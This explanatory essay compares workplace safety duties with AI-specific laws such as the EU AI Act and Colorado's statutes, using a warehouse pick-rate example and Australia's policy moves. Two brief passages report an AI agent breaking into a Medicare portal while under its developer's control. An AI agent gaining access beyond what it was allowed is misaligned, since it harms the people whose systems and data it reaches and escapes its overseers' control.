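Legislators can write a statute for AI itself, as the EU and Colorado have done, instead of stretching safety law to cover developers. The safety duty is the better tool for a warehouse pick rate, because it already applies and covers the pace of work whatever technology sets it. AI statutes do more about biased software, hiring, unexplained decisions and the companies that build AI. But they have been slow to start. The main workplace rules in the EU's AI Act will not apply until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect. Australia relied on existing law until 2026, when its government began planning AI legislation and a regulator to enforce it.

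### The argument for using safety law

The case for safety law rests on five premises:

1. Most harm from workplace AI arises from how a business uses it.
2. The business that deploys the AI can best control that harm.
3. A general duty adapts to new technology without amendment.
4. Inspectors already exist to enforce it.
5. Workers take part in finding and controlling the risks.

The same language model can draft a company's newsletter or choose which staff to dismiss, so a regulator that examined only the model would learn little about the danger. But some harm begins before any customer is involved. A hiring model may learn a bias from its training data, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was still under its developer's control. The premise that most harm comes from how employers use AI is strong for work pace and monitoring, because managers choose both. It is weaker for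 bias and fails for accidents at the developer. Nobody has counted how much harm comes from each source, so "most" is a reasonable guess.

A deployer also has only partial control over the harm. The warehouse can lower its pick rate, but it cannot retrain the vendor's model. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and for a design flaw that is often the vendor. Suppose a vendor could fix its call-routing software for $50,000, while each of its 200 customers would have to spend $5,000 on a workaround. Leaving the problem to the customers would cost $1 million in total. Supporters of safety law can correctly reply that a deployer always controls whether to use the product and for what, but that control does not fix the flaw.

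The history of the AI Act supports the claim that general duties adapt better than AI-specific statutes. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk they posed. Legislators then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Britain's 1974 duty covers an agent that restarts conveyors without any such addition. A sceptic could answer that the duty has adapted only in theory, since no regulator appears to have penalised a firm under it for an AI system, and that such broad wording gives managers very little guidance. Codes of practice can supply the missing detail, but someone has to write them first.

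There are too few safety inspectors, and most know little about software. This is a serious weakness, but a new AI statute also needs inspectors, and its regulator may start with none. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the AI Act. A specialist AI regulator could eventually understand ranking software much better than a safety inspector does, but it would be less likely to notice physical working conditions, such as a lack of seating for pickers.

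The premise about workers describes the law better than the practice. In a 2026 Australian Services Union survey of its members, only 33.2% reported consultation about AI and 32.5% reported training (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises ‘uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric’ AI rollout*). Union members have someone to insist on consultation, so the figure for other workers could well be lower. Still, a right to consultation that employers often ignore is better than no right, and the AI Act requires employers only to inform workers about a high-risk system, not to consult them.

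Even if all five premises were true, they would show only that safety law should have a large role. An AI statute could still be necessary, because a job applicant rejected by biased software has usually suffered no harm that a safety inspector can act on.

### What the EU AI Act requires at work

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules short of a ban cover "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists by use in an annex, Annex III. The employment entry covers AI that providers intend for any of these purposes:

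- recruiting or selecting people
- making decisions about promotion, dismissal or the terms of work
- allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, which would include AI that scores each picker's performance.

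The provider does most of the compliance work. Before selling a high-risk system, it must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must also examine its data for bias, prepare technical documentation, write instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it. For employment systems, the provider checks its own compliance and does not need approval from an outside body.

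The deployer's duties are lighter. An employer that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the regulator if it may present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work
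- tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

A person harmed by a significant decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. The Act requires public bodies to write an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, but a private warehouse generally doesn't have to.

A deployer takes on the much greater duties of a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts another system to a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. This could surprise firms that build their own agents. For example, a warehouse manager who connects a general-purpose chatbot to the scanner logs and asks it each week whom to discipline may have made the company a provider, which must write a technical file.

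Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre, for example, may not use software to detect boredom in its staff's voices. Under a safety duty, an inspector would have to show that such software created a risk to health, but the ban requires no evidence of harm. The ban does not cover software that detects resentment in the wording of emails, because that software does not use biometric data. Under the preamble, fatigue is a physical state and not an emotion, so the ban also does not cover a camera that monitors a lorry driver for drooping eyelids.

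The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days before that date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for employment and the other uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates apply from 2 August 2028.

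The delay may last longer than 16 months for some workers. The high-risk rules will not apply to most systems put on the market before the new date until their design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its pick-rate software in November 2027 and then leaves it largely unchanged could keep it outside the rules for years. This gives vendors a reason to put off redesigning old products, even when a redesign would make them safer.

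### Colorado and other American states

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024. It would have required firms that used high-risk AI to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, mainly to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

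Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the retreat to growing concern about overregulation. The law firm sees the same concern in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences an important decision about someone in one of seven areas, including employment. Argento, Gordon and Wang describe three main duties for employers in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*. Employers must give people clear notice, follow a set process with human review when a decision goes against someone, and keep records for at least three years. The law no longer requires impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and workers cannot sue under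 it.

The new law divides liability between developers and employers according to fault and cancels some contract clauses that would shift the cost from one to the other. Section 16 of Australia's model work health and safety Act similarly stops a business from signing away its influence over a risk.

Employers have had little time to prepare. The attorney general must adopt rules clarifying what employers have to disclose, and the deadline for those rules is also 1 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*.

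Other American laws on automated employment decisions also focus on discrimination and notice. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that discriminates in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal, and required them to tell workers when they use AI for these purposes. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

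New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, since many may not have used such tools and the rule lets employers decide whether it covers their software. That discretion is a weakness because outsiders cannot tell whether a firm that has published no audit is exempt or ignoring the law.

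None of these laws limits how fast anyone has to work. The warehouse quota laws in California and other states come closer to doing so, although they do not mention AI.

### The pick rate under both laws

Suppose the parcel company has two identical warehouses, one in Sydney and one in Rotterdam. In both, a vendor's software sets the rate of 300 items an hour, flags the slowest tenth of each shift and issues the warnings.

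The AI Act may not apply to this software. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The software is very probably AI if it uses months of past data to predict what each picker could achieve, but probably not if a manager types in "300" and the program sorts the results. A vendor could take its product outside the Act by replacing a predictive model with a simple formula, and the pickers might notice no difference. The New South Wales definition of a digital work system covers both versions because it includes any algorithm.

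If the software does count as AI, the two laws compare as follows.

| | EU AI Act (Rotterdam) | Safety law (Sydney) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act | The vendor and the warehouse | The warehouse and its directors, and possibly the vendor |
| When | From December 2027: the vendor before sale, the warehouse before and during use | Now, and for as long as the risk lasts |
| What they document | The vendor keeps a technical file, and the warehouse keeps logs for six months | No general rule requires a written assessment, but a firm without one will struggle to defend itself |
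| Who can inspect | The national authority responsible for the Act | SafeWork NSW, health and safety representatives, and union officials |
| Highest penalty for the warehouse | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater (whichever is less for small firms) | Fines in the millions of dollars, and up to ten years in prison for an individual |

The general duty applies in Sydney now, but the specific duty on digital work systems and the new union power do not yet have a start date. The employer at the Rotterdam warehouse also has a safety duty now, under the Framework Directive. The AI Act adds to that duty and allows member states to give workers more protection.

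The AI Act has larger fines, but the inspector in Sydney can act more directly. An improvement notice can require the warehouse to fix an excessive pace of work within weeks. An authority enforcing the AI Act can also order corrections or withdraw a system from the market, but it would first have to identify a fault in the software. There may be no fault if the software accurately measures workers against a rate that is too fast.

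| Problem | EU AI Act | Safety duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate injures shoulders but applies equally to everyone | Partly covered | Covered |
| A supervisor enforces the rate with a stopwatch | Not covered | Covered |
| A voice-controlled headset mishears some accents and logs the repeats as idle time | Covered, as a problem of accuracy and bias | Covered only if it endangers someone's health |
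| The headset infers frustration from pickers' voices | Banned | Covered only if it endangers someone's health |
| A hiring tool rejects older applicants | Covered | Rarely covered |
| A dismissed picker wants to know what part the software played | Right to an explanation | No such right |

The AI Act only partly covers the shoulder injuries because the vendor and the warehouse control different things. The vendor must consider only the foreseeable health risks that it can reduce through design or by providing information. It might set a maximum rate or print a warning about strain, but the warehouse then chooses 300 items an hour. The warehouse must suspend the system if it has reason to think the system endangers people. A sharp rise in injuries could therefore oblige it to act, but by then several pickers are already hurt. The safety duty requires the warehouse to look at the pace before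 anyone reports pain.

The headset with the accent problem is harder for safety law to address, because a picker who loses bonuses over it may be angry and poorer but still healthy. In New South Wales, the new duty on allocating work would require the firm to consider unlawful discrimination, though the firm would know little about how the headset was trained. The AI Act would require the vendor to check for such bias before selling the headset.

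The two laws can also reinforce each other. Suppose the vendor's instructions warn that rates above 250 items an hour may cause strain. The Rotterdam warehouse can no longer tell a safety inspector that it didn't know about the risk. Neither can the Australian warehouse, since the vendor would probably supply the same manual in Sydney. The logs that the AI Act requires would help an inspector compare the pace of work with injuries, but six months of logs may not be enough because shoulder damage can take longer to develop.

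Platforms in the EU must also comply with the Platform Work Directive. Ogletree Deakins, an American employment law firm, says the directive goes further than the AI Act but calls its safety requirements ambiguous. A delivery company's lawyers could probably tell more easily whether the company had kept its logs than whether its app put "undue pressure" on couriers.

### How Australia has chosen

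In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. That November, a Senate committee on AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the economy, including those that affect people's rights at work. It also recommended extending the workplace safety framework to cover the risks of workplace AI. According to HCAMag's *Unions express support for Senate report's recommendations*, the committee found that unions, local AI vendors, workplace lawyers and think tanks supported the safety proposal.

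In 2025 a committee of the House of Representatives proposed a code of practice under safety law that would limit the use of AI at work. According to OHS Reps' *AI and the Future of Work*, employers would have to regularly evaluate their AI models, keep humans able to control them, tell people about AI-enabled decisions, let them challenge the outcomes, and keep records for regulators. Most of these duties closely resemble the proposed guardrails, so the committee was in effect proposing to put the contents of an AI statute into a safety code. This would be quicker than passing a new Act. But a code under safety law can only explain how to meet a duty about health, so a right to challenge decisions that are unfair but don't harm health fits awkwardly in one. The Business Council of Australia and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected that the committee's proposals could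 stifle innovation and add red tape.

The government then moved away from a dedicated law, leaving the guardrails out of its National AI Plan of December 2025. On 1 April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) told the Senate committee that established laws, including those on workplace safety, would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It gave $29.8 million over four years to a new AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and advise regulators but not be a regulator. It left the safety committee's proposal on workplace AI to the national review of the model safety laws, which eventually recommended a strategy rather than a new duty.

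From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require the organisations it regulates to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to do so. This will reduce secrecy a little, but pickers may gain very little from it because the privacy statute exempts much of what private employers do with their employees' records.

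By August 2026 the government was changing its approach. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had announced an Office of AI, a set of mandatory standards, and legislation for early 2027. The government still ruled out a single framework for the whole economy. On 20 August, Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, proposed by the opposition. All this happened before OpenAI told the government about the Medicare breach in September, so the breach can't have started the change, though it probably sped it up.

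In October the joint committee wrote to the prime minister with early advice that the government should place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents (summarised in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). On 10 November the prime minister said that the planned legislation would include mandatory protections and a dedicated regulator. The committee's final report, two weeks later, made more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law.

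An Australian parliamentary committee heard that workers often feel management imposes AI on them. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers before AI tools go live, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. This recommendation is weaker than the existing safety duty, which requires businesses to consult workers about changes that may affect their health or safety.

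It is unclear whether the new standards will apply to employers. Webb and colleagues note that the prime minister did not say who the standards would bind, and think AI companies and data centre developers are most likely. If they are right, Australia will have an AI statute for developers and safety law for most deployers, a division that fits the strengths of each law fairly well. Employment ministers, unions and business groups are separately discussing workplace AI safety, which Thomsons reports is one of five priorities for a national forum on AI and employment.

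### Victoria's surveillance plan

Victoria came close to a third approach, a surveillance law that would apply whether or not the surveillance harmed anyone's health. In May 2025, a parliamentary inquiry made 18 recommendations. The state's Labor government supported 15 of them in principle and kept considering the rest, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Victorian Government backs landmark workplace surveillance reforms*. Under the recommendations, employers would have to show that surveillance was reasonable and proportionate, give notice of it, and consult workers. A dedicated regulator would oversee these requirements.

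On 20 July 2026 the Victorian government promised new laws on workplace surveillance. According to the Premier of Victoria's *Big Tech Must Stop Spying On Workers At Work* (2026), employers could collect biometric data only if they had no less intrusive option, and could not use it to read emotions without a legitimate reason, such as monitoring truck drivers for fatigue. A person would have to review any significant automated decision based on surveillance data. Workers could also see the surveillance information behind decisions about their jobs, according to OHS Reps' *Federal and Victorian Governments Announce Laws Against Intrusive Workplace Surveillance*.

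Unlike the general duty, these rules would have given the Sydney picker's colleagues in Melbourne a way to see and contest the records behind a warning. But the plan was an election promise with no bill or published draft, according to Australian Business Lawyers & Advisors' *AI and workplace surveillance*. Labor lost the election on 28 November (Xinhua, *Opposition coalition wins state election in Australia's Victoria*, 2026). The new Coalition government could still adopt the inquiry's recommendations, but it has no obligation to. Until it does, the psychosocial regulations remain Victoria's main safeguard against excessive monitoring.

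### Whether to choose one or combine them

Few people argue that safety law alone is enough. The Australian government's position in April 2026 came nearest, but it also relied on privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law. The best argument for this position is that AI statutes have so far done more to set deadlines than to protect people. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were largely cosmetic and achieved only delay. But relying on existing law would leave the gap in coverage of vendors open, and the Australian government abandoned the position within months.

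Natalie Sheard (2026) argues in *Why clearer rules on using AI in hiring would be a win* that clear rules on AI in hiring would help employers as well as applicants. This is persuasive for hiring, where safety law has little to offer and an employer may not know whether its vendor's product discriminates. It is less persuasive for the pace of work, because an AI-specific rule would not cover an employer who sets the pace with a stopwatch.

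The University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute has proposed a different kind of specific rule, a legal test of whether workplace surveillance is fair. Workers could complain to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Institute Urges Legal Fairness Test for Workplace Surveillance* (2026). They could therefore start a case without waiting for an inspector to act.

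The 2024 Senate committee and the ACTU want both kinds of law. In 2024 the ACTU welcomed the proposal to extend safety law, and its statement of 10 November 2026, *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, supports an AI regulator that can impose significant penalties. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told the joint committee that existing workplace rules do not adequately protect people from job losses, surveillance, or employers' use of their work to train AI without proper consent. Job losses and training data are largely outside the general duty, so the ACTU is right that safety law could not address them, however well inspectors enforced it.

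Combining the laws seems the best of these options, but it costs more. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act adds €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If a vendor spreads that cost over 300 warehouses, each pays about €80 to €135, which is trivial. A company that builds its own software pays the full amount for each system, on top of the safety assessment it must already do. The estimate also omits the time managers spend working out which law applies.

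The warehouse could avoid much of the duplication if both regulators agreed to accept one document recording its pick rate, the likely injuries, the checks for bias and the name of the person who can override a warning. Conflicting instructions would be a worse problem. A safety inspector might want the firm to track each picker's pace closely enough to spot fatigue, while a privacy or surveillance regulator might want it to collect only hourly totals. Because a depot manager cannot settle such conflicts, the regulators would have to do so between themselves.

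The other drawback of relying on a general duty is uncertainty. Businesses told Safe Work Australia's review that they want safety laws that are simple to understand and specific to their industry. An AI statute offers some certainty, but mainly about paperwork, such as whether the logs go back six months. The AI Act doesn't specify how much human oversight is enough, just as safety law doesn't specify whether 300 items an hour is too many.

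An industry code would help more than another general statute. A warehouse code could require firms to test a new work rate on one shift, count missed breaks and reports of pain for a month, and lower the rate if either rose. An AI statute could then require vendors to make those records available and to warn customers before an update changes the rate. The code would give small warehouses a starting point, though firms would still have to judge harder cases themselves.
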